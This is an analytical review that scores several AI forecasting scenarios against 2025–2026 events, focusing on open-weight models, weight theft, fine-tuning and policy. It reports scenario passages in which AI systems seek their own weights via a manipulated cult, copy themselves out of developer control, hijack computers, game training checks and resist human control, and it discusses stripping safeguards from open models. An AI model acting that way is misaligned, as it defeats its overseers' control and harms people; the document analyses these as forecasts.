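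A half-finished merger should leave some trace in what the companies do, such as fewer competing flagships or an end to publication, although a secret state programme could exist alongside their public work. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max private, but it had done the same with all but one of its earlier Max models. The state's main known step toward control was October's draft list of export restrictions, which exempts technology that is already public. On present evidence, the prediction that nationalisation would begin in mid-2026 is wrong. The merger is not predicted to be complete until mid-2027.

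Chinese companies shared weights in 2026 by publishing them, so each could download the others' released models. This gave them part of what the collective provides in AI 2027, without a government order. They still kept their data, chips and unreleased models to themselves. Unlike in the story, OpenBrain's real counterparts could download the same weights.

A government that nationalised its AI companies would have to decide early whether they could go on publishing. Every open release would let the Americans study the collective's work, but Chinese companies would lose users and influence abroad if they stopped. AI 2027 describes how the collective cuts its data centres off from outside networks and separates its staff into groups, so it probably assumes that publication would stop. But nobody in the story makes that decision, which is surprising because the scenario uses the open-weight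 model R1 as its yardstick for China.

### The theft of Agent-2

In February 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2. According to an appendix, spies use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 of OpenBrain's servers and copy roughly 4% of the model from each. They keep the transfers slow enough to avoid a conspicuous jump in network traffic and still copy the whole file, about 2.5 terabytes, in under two hours.

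The date AI 2027 gives for the theft has not yet arrived. So far, weights have mostly moved out of Chinese companies, which release them to anyone who wants them. In September 2026, American officials complained about distillation, not stolen weights.

Open models would also matter to China's plan to steal a model from OpenBrain. In mid-2026, Chinese leaders debate whether to steal Agent-1 immediately or wait for something better, because they expect to succeed only once. In the story's early 2026, an open model takes less than eight months to match OpenBrain's public model. If that continued, an open equivalent of Agent-1 would be available by about the end of 2026. Waiting for Agent-2 would then clearly be the better plan, since China could soon download a model like Agent-1. AI 2027 has the leaders consider OpenBrain's improving security but not the possibility of an open equivalent.

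### Agent-1-mini

Late in 2026, just as its competitors seem to be catching up, OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini. It costs a tenth as much as Agent-1 and is "more easily fine-tuned for different applications".

AI 2027 doesn't explain how customers fine-tune Agent-1-mini. Closed developers usually offer fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private variant of the model on them, and the customer uses the variant through the developer's servers without receiving the weights. The developer can inspect the examples and refuse a suspicious job. Agent-1-mini is almost certainly closed, because OpenBrain is trying to keep Agent-1's weights from China at this point and would be unlikely to publish those of a closely related model.

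In reality, open models faced little competition in much of this market by late 2026. Leading ones cost about a tenth as much as closed competitors in some uses, the same ratio as in the story, and outsiders had made more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen alone. Closed developers also sold cheap models, and the fine-tuned variants on their servers don't appear in any public count, so nobody can tell whether businesses adapted open or closed models more often. AI 2027 correctly predicted that customers would want cheap models they could adapt. In its story, the leading closed company met all of that demand, although a capable open model had appeared a few months earlier.

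The prediction is partly right. The story's 2026 is calm partly because outsiders can adapt a model only through OpenBrain's service, which lets the company stop them from removing its safeguards.

### Weights in the hands of terrorists

AI 2027's clearest argument against publishing weights is in its July 2027 entry, though it isn't presented as one. A week before releasing Agent-3-mini, OpenBrain gives it to outside evaluators. One of them fine-tunes it on public data about biological weapons. The model then gives amateurs detailed instructions for designing such a weapon, and the instructions look alarmingly effective. The government believes terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation.

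OpenBrain had removed such data from Agent-3's training. AI 2027 notes in a footnote that anyone able to fine-tune the model could restore the knowledge using data from the internet. OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini anyway because the model is very hard to trick into helping while it runs on OpenBrain's servers, so its safety depends on nobody else having the weights.

The same argument applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot filtered the training data to limit the model's hacking skills but published the weights, so outsiders can try to train it in the missing skills. Filtering makes this more expensive but not impossible.

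OpenBrain's solution doesn't address fine-tuning by customers. Easy fine-tuning was a selling point of Agent-1-mini, and if OpenBrain offered the same service for Agent-3-mini, a terrorist posing as a customer could try what the evaluator did. The company would have to check every customer's data or stop offering fine-tuning, and AI 2027 doesn't say which it does.

The story's open model raises a more serious problem about biological weapons. Agent-1 could give terrorists "substantial help" with designing them, and only its training to refuse prevents this. If open models stayed less than eight months behind OpenBrain's releases, one as capable as Agent-1 would exist by about the end of 2026, and anyone could train the refusals away. An open equivalent of Agent-3-mini would follow by early 2028. Yet in the race ending, people in December 2027 dismiss earlier warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons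 as scaremongering because no attack has happened.

Several explanations could reconcile these passages. The Chinese collective may have stopped publishing, American developers may have grown more cautious, or open models may have fallen behind once AI began to speed up OpenBrain's research. In the slowdown ending, the President shuts down the advanced AI projects of the five next-largest American companies in November 2027, which would remove some possible publishers. But AI 2027 includes an open-weight model in early 2026 and needed to explain why its successors disappear, and it gives neither these explanations nor any other.

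The AI Futures Project graded the passage about Agent-1 and judged that abilities relevant to bioweapons were on track, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised the official risk levels of their closed models in 2025. In 2026 open models caught up with the closed models of late 2025 on general tests, but those tests don't show whether they caught up in biology. No catastrophe has followed.

### Scores

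| Element | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strong open-weight models exist | Right | Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 in April 2026. If the test is 10^27 operations, wrong: no open model is known to have passed it |
| Lag | Right on public tests, partly right on private ones | The story implies less than eight months, and estimates for 2026 run from two to ten |
| Who releases them | Silent; China: silent or wrong | The open model has no developer. The wider plot suggests that Chinese companies stop publishing by the end of 2026 |
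| Outside fine-tuners | Partly right | Customers adapt a cheap model, but a closed one. The bioweapons test is not yet due |
| Consequences | Mostly not yet due | The theft, the fear of terrorists and the activists all belong to 2027 |

China gets two scores because AI 2027 never states that Chinese companies stop publishing their models. On a narrow reading, it makes no prediction about Chinese open releases. On a broad reading, the secretive national collective it describes leaves no room for companies that publish their best models, and events contradict that. The broad reading is more convincing here than it was for Kokotajlo's 2021 story, because AI 2027 describes the collective's security in detail and its authors knew that DeepSeek had published R1.

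The prediction about Agent-0 deserves modest credit for difficulty, about a 2 on the five-point scale that the LessWrong evaluation used for Kokotajlo's earlier story. Aschenbrenner had got the same question wrong in June 2024, but R1 had come out since, and by April 2025 the recent trend was for an open model to trail by a few months. AI 2027 based its account of 2025 and 2026 largely on extending trends, according to its authors. It would have been harder to predict that the strongest open models would come from several competing Chinese companies and that Meta would fall behind, and AI 2027 did not attempt this.

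### The authors' own grading

Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 on the AI Futures Project's blog on 12 February 2026. They estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, but this figure depends on how they combined the results. They averaged by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. A simple average of the individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. They preferred averaging by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered a less central measure of progress.

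Some predictions did better than the headline result. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in AI 2027. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than OpenBrain's does in the scenario.

The commentary doesn't mention open weights, partly because it stops at the end of 2025 and the sentence about an open-weight model opens the story's account of competition in 2026. But even within 2025, the commentary compares only American companies when judging how close the race was. It also quotes the story's sentence about the arms race with China, but comments only on how much AI was helping with research. A comparison with DeepSeek or Moonshot would have fitted either passage.

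The AI 2027 team listed what they would watch during 2026: how much AI speeds up AI research, the revenues and valuations of the leading companies, the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and other benchmarks. None of these measures how far behind open models are or how widely people use them.

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) revised the group's forecasts without grading the 2026 chapters line by line. Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of the new evidence was the performance of three closed models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on coding tasks. Closed models are a sensible choice for forecasting when the first company will automate programming, because the leading companies will probably get there first.

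The slower pace would also delay the events that are not yet due. At 65% of the predicted speed, an event that AI 2027 placed 22 months after publication would take about 34 months, which moves the theft of a model like Agent-2 from February 2027 to early 2028. The warning about Agent-3-mini would move from July 2027 to the autumn of 2028. A scorer who goes by the calendar will mark both wrong if they don't happen in 2027. A scorer more interested in the reasoning would wait until models with those abilities exist, then check whether comparable weights are already free to download.

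## Five shorter vignettes, 2022 to early 2025

Coverage of open-weight models in the three famous vignettes ranges from nothing to about a page. It varies even more in less famous stories from the same years. One never mentions such models, while another mentions them more than a dozen times and gets much of 2025 and 2026 right.

Marius Hobbhahn's *The next decades might be wild* came out on 15 December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT. Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like" inspired it, but Hobbhahn's story moves forward a decade at a time. In it, AI is useful but unreliable until 2030, transforms the economy in the 2030s, and makes most important decisions after 2050.

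*What 2025 looks like* (2023), by Ruby, a member of the team that runs the forum LessWrong, covers only 2023 to 2025, and OpenAI dominates the story. GPT-5 disappoints people in 2024. GPT-6 follows in early 2025 and answers people's email, does their taxes and buys their Christmas presents. Unemployment reaches 10% to 20%.

Nathan Young's *The World in 2029* (2024) is about a page long and gives a probability for almost every claim. Young is silent on all five elements and doesn't mention open models, leaked weights, outside fine-tuning or Chinese releases. His closest claim is a 75% chance that the top labs are "still in control of their models" in 2029. When he asked readers how to improve the piece, those on the Effective Altruism Forum brought up cultivated meat, malaria and dating.

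Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (February 2025) is by far the longest of these stories. In it, AI takes over programming in the late 2020s and robots take over manual work in the 2030s. By 2040 humans make almost no meaningful decisions about where the world is going. Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, published the same month, has not been scored, so the comparison covers only four stories.

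### Bots built on public models

In Hobbhahn's story, set some time before 2030, a self-employed YouTuber who used to work on language models fine-tunes "a publicly available pre-trained model" on the writings of prominent Nazis. He calls it GPT-Hitler and connects it to Twitter, planning to run it for a week and make a video about it. The night before the sixth day, a well-known right-wing figure shares one of its posts. While the YouTuber sleeps, the bot takes more than 10,000 actions and insults over 1,000 people. He goes to prison for a couple of years.

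Another YouTuber, Yannic Kilcher, had already done most of this with his 4chan bots earlier in 2022. Hobbhahn doesn't mention Kilcher, but the two cases are so similar that the prediction deserves little credit for difficulty. Only the viral success and the prison sentence are new.

Ruby's prediction is more specific, so it makes a better test. In the story's 2024, OpenAI trains its models not to serve as propaganda bots, but people who want such bots find "pretty good alternatives elsewhere, e.g. fine-tuned versions of LLaMA". They use these to flood discussion of that year's American election.

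*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024), from Clemson University, describes a network that did almost exactly this. At least 686 accounts posed as conservatives and used language models to reply to real users' posts. They worked against Republican candidates in primaries and against Democrats in general elections. According to Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024), the operators started with ChatGPT and switched in June to Dolphin, which has fewer restrictions. Dolphin is a family of open-weight derivatives built on several companies' models, including Meta's, so the version the bots used may or may not have descended from LLaMA.

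Ruby was right about who would use open models and why, but greatly overestimated the effect. In the story, most people give up on online discussion, and many stop trusting what they read. *Digital Yard Signs* counted just over 130,000 posts from the real network since January, about 190 per account, or less than one a day. Few people engaged with them. Linvill told Axios that AI posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters. Across X, AI wrote roughly 1.4% of the texts about the presidential election.

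There may have been more networks like this one. Linvill and Warren note that researchers had identified and thoroughly studied relatively few large campaigns of this kind, and a well-run one would be harder to find. But if a hidden campaign had driven most people away from online discussion, someone would have noticed that they had left.

The outsiders in Laine's story use open models more for companionship than to influence votes. People fine-tune Llama models to produce sexual images and audio, and by 2026 video. When South Korea bans personalised AI companions in 2027, addicts use open models to get around the ban. It is too early to score the 2027 forecast. The earlier part is right in substance, since anyone can now download a model that somebody has stripped of its safeguards. Llama was a poor choice of base model, though, because Qwen had largely replaced it by 2026.

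### Free models and the companies that charge

Hobbhahn also writes that before 2030 some companies or collectives call for the democratisation of AI and "irreversibly spread access to countless powerful models without any auditing". The word "irreversibly" makes it fairly clear that he means open weights, because a company can always withdraw a service. In his vignette, people who worry about safety object, but their objections go unheard amid the beautiful AI images on Twitter.

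GPT-J, BLOOM and Stable Diffusion were already out, so Hobbhahn needed little foresight to expect more open models. Expecting them to be powerful took more foresight, since no open language model was then close to the best closed ones. He was right, and powerful open models arrived years before his deadline. His phrase "without any auditing" is too strong, since there are published scores for the hacking skills of at least one open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

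He doesn't consider how free models would affect companies that sell theirs. In his version of the 2030s, a few giants buy or copy every promising startup, and a company with a one-year lead may take the whole market. Taking the whole market would be harder if customers could download last year's best model for free.

Laine writes that in 2025 and 2026, Meta, DeepSeek and others are behind in reasoning but still threaten the leading labs, because they give away models that are "good enough" for most purposes, including chatbots, image generation, sorting and processing text, and business writing. In his scenario, OpenAI is the most exposed because it depends on consumers and its products compete with those of the developers who pay to use its models, which drives many of them to switch. It plans to be the first to build an AI that can replace an office worker, and to turn its lead over open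 source into revenue of more than a tenth of world GDP.

This fits the way many companies divided their work between cheap and expensive models in 2026. The threat to the labs is harder to see, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues grew quickly. Laine never says their revenue would fall, and he expects OpenAI to have enough money for its plans. He is partly right about the commercial pressure, but he didn't foresee that OpenAI would publish its own open-weight models six months later.

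One of Laine's two statements about lag is that the gap between the labs and open source is "never more than a year in 2025-2027". The estimates for 2026 are all under a year, so this is right so far, with one year to go.

The other is that the leading labs pull further ahead of the rest after 2025, although DeepSeek stays competitive. Laine's reason is that reinforcement learning is difficult. Models have to try long sequences of actions, which makes it harder to spread the work over many chips. When a model fails to learn, its developers often can't tell whether they made a mistake or the task is too hard. They also have to choose what to reward. All this raises the cost of taking part.

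Aschenbrenner had also expected these techniques to help the leading labs, but his reason was that the labs would keep them secret. Neither secrecy nor difficulty widened the gap on public tests. By SemiAnalysis's measure, open models caught up with the leading models of late 2025 faster than they had with o1-preview. DeepSeek published its method along with R1, which probably helped other labs solve the problems Laine describes, though he treats them as something each lab has to work through internally.

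### The decision in Beijing

Hobbhahn mentions China only in connection with Taiwan's chips and rising tension with the United States. In Ruby's story, the Chinese Communist Party is spending enormous sums on AI by 2024 and has assured developers that they won't get into serious trouble if a model strays from the party line. Officials in Washington are frightened and commit more firmly to the race. Neither writer says whether Chinese companies publish their weights.

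In Laine's story, as the party becomes more serious about AI in late 2025 and 2026, top government officials privately debate whether DeepSeek should stop publishing its models. They decide that it should continue, mainly so that the rest of the world builds on Chinese AI. The attention R1 received helps persuade them.

Laine got the outcome right. DeepSeek and Moonshot both published flagship models in 2026, and October's draft export controls did not stop them. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say whether the debate took place or what decided it. Laine has DeepSeek leading the Chinese industry and doesn't mention Alibaba or Moonshot, but Alibaba's Qwen became the most popular base for derivatives, and Moonshot had the strongest open model at the end of 2026.

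One reader objected that Laine had the party noticing AI far too late. The reader wrote that China had adopted a plan for AI in 2017 and that open models rivalling American ones were part of that policy. The record gives this only limited support. Baidu and Moonshot, for example, kept most of their work closed until 2025. If the government had been telling companies to publish since 2017, they were slow to comply. A general preference for open source would fit the record better, and would also fit Laine's story.

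In Laine's story, the American government also decides against restricting open models, because officials want innovation, China isn't restricting its models either, and the military's secret projects use closed models anyway. The prediction was right, and innovation and competition with China were both behind the White House's actual policy of July 2025. The White House went further by encouraging open releases, which Laine's officials merely allow. The prediction wasn't very difficult, because federal policy had been heading that way since the previous summer.

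Laine expects India to build products on Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral models from about 2026, to replace the outsourced services that AI is making obsolete. The usual download counts can't test this, because they assign a model to its developer's country and don't show who builds on it.

### Theft, leaks and biology

Hobbhahn's most dangerous open model is a very powerful AI that a pharmaceutical company uses to design medicines in the 2030s. The company refuses calls to share it, but hackers steal it and make it public in the name of democracy. Somebody else then uses it to design a pathogen and releases the pathogen at Dubai airport. About 1,000 people die, and the outbreak stops only because the virus kills its hosts faster than it can spread. The public loses interest within a week, and no major law follows.

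None of these events is due yet, but a much milder version of the first step came quickly. Less than three months after Hobbhahn's story appeared, LLaMA leaked beyond the researchers Meta had approved, without anyone having to hack anything. In both the story and the real case, the outcome was the same as if the company had published the model deliberately. That is an important difference from *AI 2027*, where the Chinese government steals Agent-2 and keeps it to itself.

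In another of his stories, set in the 2030s, a personal assistant tries to get hold of its own weights. The company's security is too good for it to reach them over the internet, so it starts a cult among lonely people who live near the data centre and can break in for it.

In Laine's story, tests show by 2027 that the best models, including open ones that nobody needs to steal, could meaningfully help someone engineer a pandemic. Governments take some precautions, mostly with models offered through a company's service, but without a major incident they don't care enough to do more. By 2030 most developers, including Chinese and open-source ones, deliberately limit their models' biological skills, but models on the dark web will still design a pandemic agent for anyone who asks. Civilisation survives because laboratory work is hard, few people want to kill everyone, and AI surveillance is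 widespread.

In a March 2025 comment, a reader who had been studying how much AI helps with engineering pandemics wrote that these dates were too late. The reader said biologists were already using the best models every day and getting endlessly patient advice on the practical laboratory skills that Laine counts as a barrier. The reader also doubted that developers could remove the dangerous knowledge. Much of ordinary molecular biology uses parts of viruses and bacteria, so a model trained on the field also learns a good deal about pathogens. If that is right, filtering will be less effective in biology than Laine assumes, especially for open models, whose developers can't fall back on monitoring users. It is too early to judge this disagreement against events.

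### Scores

| Element | Hobbhahn, December 2022 | Ruby, May 2023 | Young, March 2024 | Laine, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong open-weight models exist | Right | Partly right: good enough for bots, but none near the frontier | Silent | Right |
| Lag | Silent | Silent | Silent | Right so far on the one-year limit; wrong on the widening gap |
| Who releases them | Right: companies and collectives; China: silent | Right for 2024: Meta; China: silent | Silent; China: silent | Partly right: DeepSeek continued, but Meta faded; China: right |
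| Outside fine-tuners | Right | Right | Silent | Partly right: they remove restrictions, but Llama lost its lead |
| Consequences | Not yet due | Wrong: online discussion did not collapse | Silent | Right on American policy, partly right on commercial pressure; biology not yet due |

Most of the correct entries for Hobbhahn and Ruby deserve about a 2 on the LessWrong evaluation's five-point difficulty scale, because each had a recent example to follow. Laine's forecast that China would choose to keep publishing deserves about a 3. R1 had just come out, but one successful release didn't show that the government would tolerate further releases.

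### Before and after the LLaMA leak

Ruby's story came out two months after the leak, but almost all of the text dates from mid-March 2023, about two weeks after the leak. The leak clearly influenced the story, since Ruby names LLaMA. But Hobbhahn had already described an outsider who turns a public model into an abusive bot, so the leak added a name and an earlier date to an existing idea.

The leak did not lead these writers to pay more attention to open models. Hobbhahn has several passages on them, Ruby has one clear mention, and Young, writing a year after the leak, has none. Even in Ruby's story, open models do not appear after 2024. GPT-6 quickly detects people who try to get around its restrictions and cuts off their access. The obvious response is to use an open model, as the propagandists did the year before, but nobody in the story's 2025 does.

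Differences between authors may reflect their interests or the length of their stories, so it helps that two of them reviewed their own work soon after the leak. In early April 2023 Hobbhahn added a note to *The next decades might be wild*. He now expected many of the events he had set in the 2030s to happen before 2030, and thought that an AI would effectively be running a company like Google. He didn't mention LLaMA, although a model's escape from its owner is central to his story.

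Ruby wrote in May that the draft felt out of date after six weeks, and listed some of the news since then in a comment under *What 2025 looks like*. The list included military uses of AI and programs that let language models act as agents, but not Alpaca or Vicuna, the cheap LLaMA derivatives that had appeared that spring. After some feedback, Ruby did say it would have been good to cover "the state of other models", meaning models outside the GPT series. Both writers seem to have considered the leak a minor event.

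### Before and after R1

The effect of R1 is easier to see. In Laine's vignette, R1 frightens American business in early 2025 and later influences the Chinese government. It is hard to imagine him devoting a scene to whether one Chinese company should keep publishing if R1 had not come out.

His other main idea, that free models could hurt OpenAI by being good enough, owes less to R1. It depends on Meta as much as on DeepSeek, and a writer could have argued it in 2024. Laine also had far more space than Young, so some of the difference between them would probably exist even if R1 had never come out.

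R1 did not push every writer in this direction. *AI 2027* came out two months after Laine, with the same public evidence available, and used R1 to measure how far behind China was. Its account of 2026 still gave open models only part of a sentence.

The two stories differ most over what the Chinese government wants. It takes charge of AI at about the same time in both. In *AI 2027* it merges the companies' research and guards the results, because whoever first automates AI research will win. Laine's officials want other countries to depend on Chinese models, and secrecy would defeat that purpose.

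This is plausible in Laine's story because a lead of a few months never becomes decisive. Anthropic builds superhuman AI researchers in 2028, but they still have to wait for experiments that use huge amounts of computation, and they don't seem vastly better than people at judging which research is worth doing. One reader, who calculated that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after that point, called this a major disagreement. If the reader is right, China's officials would have much more reason to stop publishing in 2027 or 2028 than they had in 2026.

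## Scenarios that made openness a driver of the story

Laine gave open models a larger role than any other single author of the period did, but AI would have transformed the world he imagined even without them. Open models change the outcome in two sets of scenarios for policymakers, one produced by the British government in 2023 and the other by the Centre for Future Generations in 2025.

Each set contains several futures that cannot all happen, and neither group presents its stories as predictions. A correct detail in one of five stories therefore earns less credit than it would in a vignette that describes only one future. It matters more whether any story in the set resembles what happened.

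### Access as an uncertainty

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers on scientific evidence, prepared its scenarios for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. It did most of the underlying research between April and September of that year. LLaMA had already leaked by April, and Meta released Llama 2 in July.

GO-Science built its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) from 27 uncertain factors, which it grouped under five headings: capability, access, safety, use and international cooperation. Each heading had two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. GO-Science removed the ones that seemed incoherent, and experts voted for the final five from the remaining 13.

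At the controlled end of the access scale, large technology companies run expensive models and sell access to them. At the open end, start-ups and open-source developers make cheaper models that need less computation and often run locally. The scale therefore assumes that developers who publish weights are small and that their models use little computation. This was already doubtful in 2023, when Meta, a giant company, published its weights. By 2026 the strongest open models had trillions of parameters, and they don't clearly fit anywhere on the scale.

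GO-Science's experts thought open access fitted best with lower capability, because open developers would catch up with the big labs if progress slowed. They also linked open access to lower safety, since regulators would struggle to oversee so many developers, though they accepted that more people would be looking for faults.

The link between openness and danger is stronger in the finished stories. On scales from 1 to 5, the two stories with the most open access score 1 and 2 for safety, while the three with the most controlled access score 4, 4 and 5. Capability shows no such pattern, since the two open stories score 5 and 3, and the story in which AI disappoints everyone has controlled access.

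GO-Science deliberately left out largely benign futures, and any new action by the British government, so that officials could test policies against hard cases. That partly explains why the scenarios are gloomy, but not why the open ones are the unsafe ones. In the closed scenarios, the trouble comes from unemployment, disappointed investors or a system too general for anyone to evaluate fully.

### "Unpredictable Advanced AI"

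In this story, closed models improve steadily through the mid-2020s, but conflict disrupts the supply of chips and new training data becomes scarce. Several well-known developers, worried about the power of a few companies, leave the big labs for open-source projects. Developers on these projects can't afford many chips, so they learn to combine narrower systems in ways that need less computation.

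In the late 2020s they produce agents that can plan long tasks and teach themselves to use new software. The big labs do not expect this and need a few weeks to catch up. In those weeks a small number of people use the agents to do a great deal of good and harm. Some agents pirate software or hijack other people's computers to reach their goals. Criminals and hostile states attack infrastructure and public services, and by 2030 intelligence agencies know of terrorist groups using the agents to develop bioweapons. Academics use the agents to discover vaccines and new materials for storing energy.

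The breakthrough is not yet due, but GO-Science listed events in 2025 that would lead to it. One of these, a shortage of advanced chips after a conflict disrupted a key manufacturer, did not happen. The largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, much of it on AI infrastructure.

In the story, the shortage then pushes open developers towards frugal methods. This was partly right, but for a different reason. American export controls limited the chips that Chinese companies could buy, and DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a restricted chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. That scarcity may well have encouraged DeepSeek's efficiency, but DeepSeek was a company with its own data centre.

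GO-Science's other open story, "AI 'Wild West'", has weaker models and more crime. It makes a better forecast for 2025: authoritarian states' AI products sell around the world because they are capable and cheap, and some British people use them while many stay wary. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 fits this well, though GO-Science doesn't say whether the products have open weights. The forecast deserves about a 3 for difficulty on the LessWrong evaluation's five-point scale, since few people in Britain were watching Chinese language models in 2023. GO-Science also forecast that criminals would sell add-ons to open models for phishing and identity theft, which was much easier to predict because WormGPT was already on sale.

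### Two axes and a plateau

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, published 10 July 2025) places five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations approximately along two axes. The first is the speed of progress, which depends largely on whether AI comes to automate AI research. The second is how concentrated development is, from a single dominant developer to many competing ones. Openness is not one of the axes, and each scenario treats it differently.

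Open models do best in "Plateau", the slow and decentralised story. Developers run out of good internet text, and synthetic data is expensive and doesn't help much. Companies train agents by trial and error, with software checking the results, but the agents learn to get bad results past the checks. American investment dries up during a trade war. Europe spends more, and by the end of 2025 one European company has almost caught up with the American and Chinese leaders.

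In one scenario, progress has nearly stopped by late 2026, so developers use distillation to fit good models onto phones and laptops. Some companies publish their older or smaller models. Local groups adapt these to their own languages and communities, or turn them into therapy chatbots and partners for writing fiction.

Small models did spread, as the download counts show, but frontier progress did not stop. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update of the British set, cites measurements by the evaluator METR of the longest software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. Their length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. Investment also kept growing, and the update names no European company among the leading developers.

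The Centre had evidence that models could spread quickly without a slowdown. In a paper on open-weight models the same month, Özcan and colleagues reported that five of the ten most downloaded text models were advanced, general-purpose and less than a year old.

"Plateau" has two endings, which depend on the result of a huge training run that the leading company, FrontierAI, starts in 2027. In the first, the run disappoints and investors pull out. Open models keep prices low, people have time to adapt, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary tool that almost everyone can use.

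In the other ending, the run succeeds. Four months later OmniAI, the leading American open-weight company, matches it. OmniAI worries about the model's hacking skills, so it adds protection against malicious fine-tuning and withholds the software that turns the model into a reliable agent. Volunteers soon write their own version. In December 2027 a research group breaks the protection without making the model worse.

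Uncensored copies then spread, and hackers overwhelm small companies, shops and local governments with large numbers of mostly unsophisticated attacks. In 2028 the United States, the EU and China ban the publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of closed models sell expensive protection to the victims.

Openness therefore helps in the ending where progress stays slow and is disastrous in the one where progress speeds up. A four-month lag is realistic by 2026 standards, and so is the failure of the safeguards, since people already strip them from published models. The scenario's date for the wave of attacks has not yet arrived.

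### How the faster stories remove open models

In three of the other stories in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, AI advances further and someone stops or restricts the publication of strong models.

In "Big AI", investors are the first to push OmniAI away from open releases. After its new agent disappoints in early 2026, the company decides to sell its best models and publish only smaller, older ones. Someone then uses open models to make deepfakes of the President. The big American companies, including OmniAI, urge the White House to restrict open releases, and officials start drafting a law.

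OmniAI resembles Meta, whose Llama 4 had disappointed three months before the scenarios came out. In "Big AI", Chinese companies struggle for lack of chips and are more than a year behind by early 2027, but in reality they took over Meta's position. The forecast about Washington failed within two weeks of the scenarios' publication, when the White House called for more open-weight models.

The two endings of "Big AI" suggest how open models might help countries without a leading AI company. In one, the United States bans large open releases at home, but Europe requires developers to publish any model they build with public money. European models are slightly worse than American ones but good enough for customers to switch to. In the other, the United States also stops cloud companies abroad from hosting large training runs for open models. When American companies threaten to leave Europe,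 Europeans have nothing to replace them with.

In "Arms race", the Chinese government merges its AI companies into a consortium in the second half of 2026, and they "cease publishing model weights". *AI 2027* has a similar merger but doesn't specify what happens to Chinese open releases. The Centre's version is clearer, so it is easier to mark wrong. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026.

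"Diplomacy" takes up open models only in 2029. By then an AI agent has copied itself out of its developer's control, and a safety-minded company has warned that a single successful jailbreak could help terrorists make a bioweapon. The United States and China want to keep the technology from terrorists without giving up their own progress, so they refuse to stop their research but agree to ban open models trained with more than 10^27 operations.

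These limits might not cover the most dangerous open models. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth of the operations allowed under the lower limit, and training Llama 3.1 405B took about a third. Kimi K3 is far bigger, but if about 154 billion of its parameters are active at a time, Moonshot could have trained it on about 110 trillion tokens before reaching the lower limit, seven times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Reinforcement learning could use much of the compute allowed under that limit. Even so, a government that wanted to stop dangerous open releases would probably have to test what models can do as well as count training operations.

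### Replies to AI 2027

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published *My response to AI 2027* in July 2025. His main objection is that the leading AI in *AI 2027* gains enormous power while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if AI can cure most diseases within a few years, people should also be much better protected against engineered pandemics, hacking and manipulation.

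Buterin's argument is more about spreading defensive technology than about open weights, but the two are connected. A person facing a very persuasive AI would want another AI on their side, and no distant company can turn an open-weight model on their own computer against them. An open model appears in *AI 2027* in early 2026 but plays no further part. In Buterin's version, its successors would be helping hospitals, companies and small countries defend themselves.

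Attackers could use the same models, and many defences are slow to install. A city can't improve the air filters in all its buildings in the few months between two model releases, for example. Buterin's argument is weakest if AI research suddenly accelerates, because a defender whose model is a few months old could then be badly outmatched. His reply can't be scored against events because it has no dated story, but at least one real example supports it, Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model to investigate a break-in.

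Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* came out in the same month as *AI 2027*, and people often contrast the two, though it isn't a reply. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy, however fast the models improve. They oppose relying on restricted access for safety, because a society that depends on a few well-guarded systems is vulnerable if one of them fails. Their case for openness is easier to accept if the world has those decades to adapt.

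### Scores

| Element | GO-Science, 2023 | Centre for Future Generations, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong open-weight models exist | Partly right: open developers make useful components in 2025, when DeepSeek already had a model near the frontier | Partly right in "Plateau", where companies publish mostly old or small models; wrong in "Arms race" |
| Lag | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Who releases them | Partly right: independent developers, where companies led; China: silent on weights | Partly right: the leading American publisher falters; China: wrong in "Arms race" |
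| Outside fine-tuners | Right: they make tools for fraud | Partly right: they adapt small models, though many only repackage them |
| Consequences | Not yet due | Wrong on American restrictions in 2026; the hacking wave and the bans are not yet due |

### Fast progress and open models together

The next table compares the stories that say most about open models, including two from GO-Science's 2026 update.

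| Story | Progress | Strongest open models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unpredictable Advanced AI" (2023) | Steady, then a leap | At the frontier | Cyberattacks, bioweapon plots |
| "AI 'Wild West'" (2023) | Moderate | Competitive | Fraud and espionage |
| "Plateau", first ending (2025) | Stalls | Small, widely used | Cheap and useful AI |
| "Plateau", second ending (2025) | Stalls, then leaps | Four months behind | Mass hacking |
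| "Big AI" (2025) | Steady | Restricted from 2027 | A few companies dominate |
| "Arms race" (2025) | Fast | China stops publishing in 2026 | Confrontation over Taiwan |
| "Diplomacy" (2025) | Fast | Restricted from 2029 | A treaty or an unstable pause |
| "Open Frontier" (2026) | Slows after 2028 | Close to the frontier | Cyberattacks, rogue systems |
| "Take-Off" (2026) | Accelerates | Leading developers stop publishing | AI resists human control |

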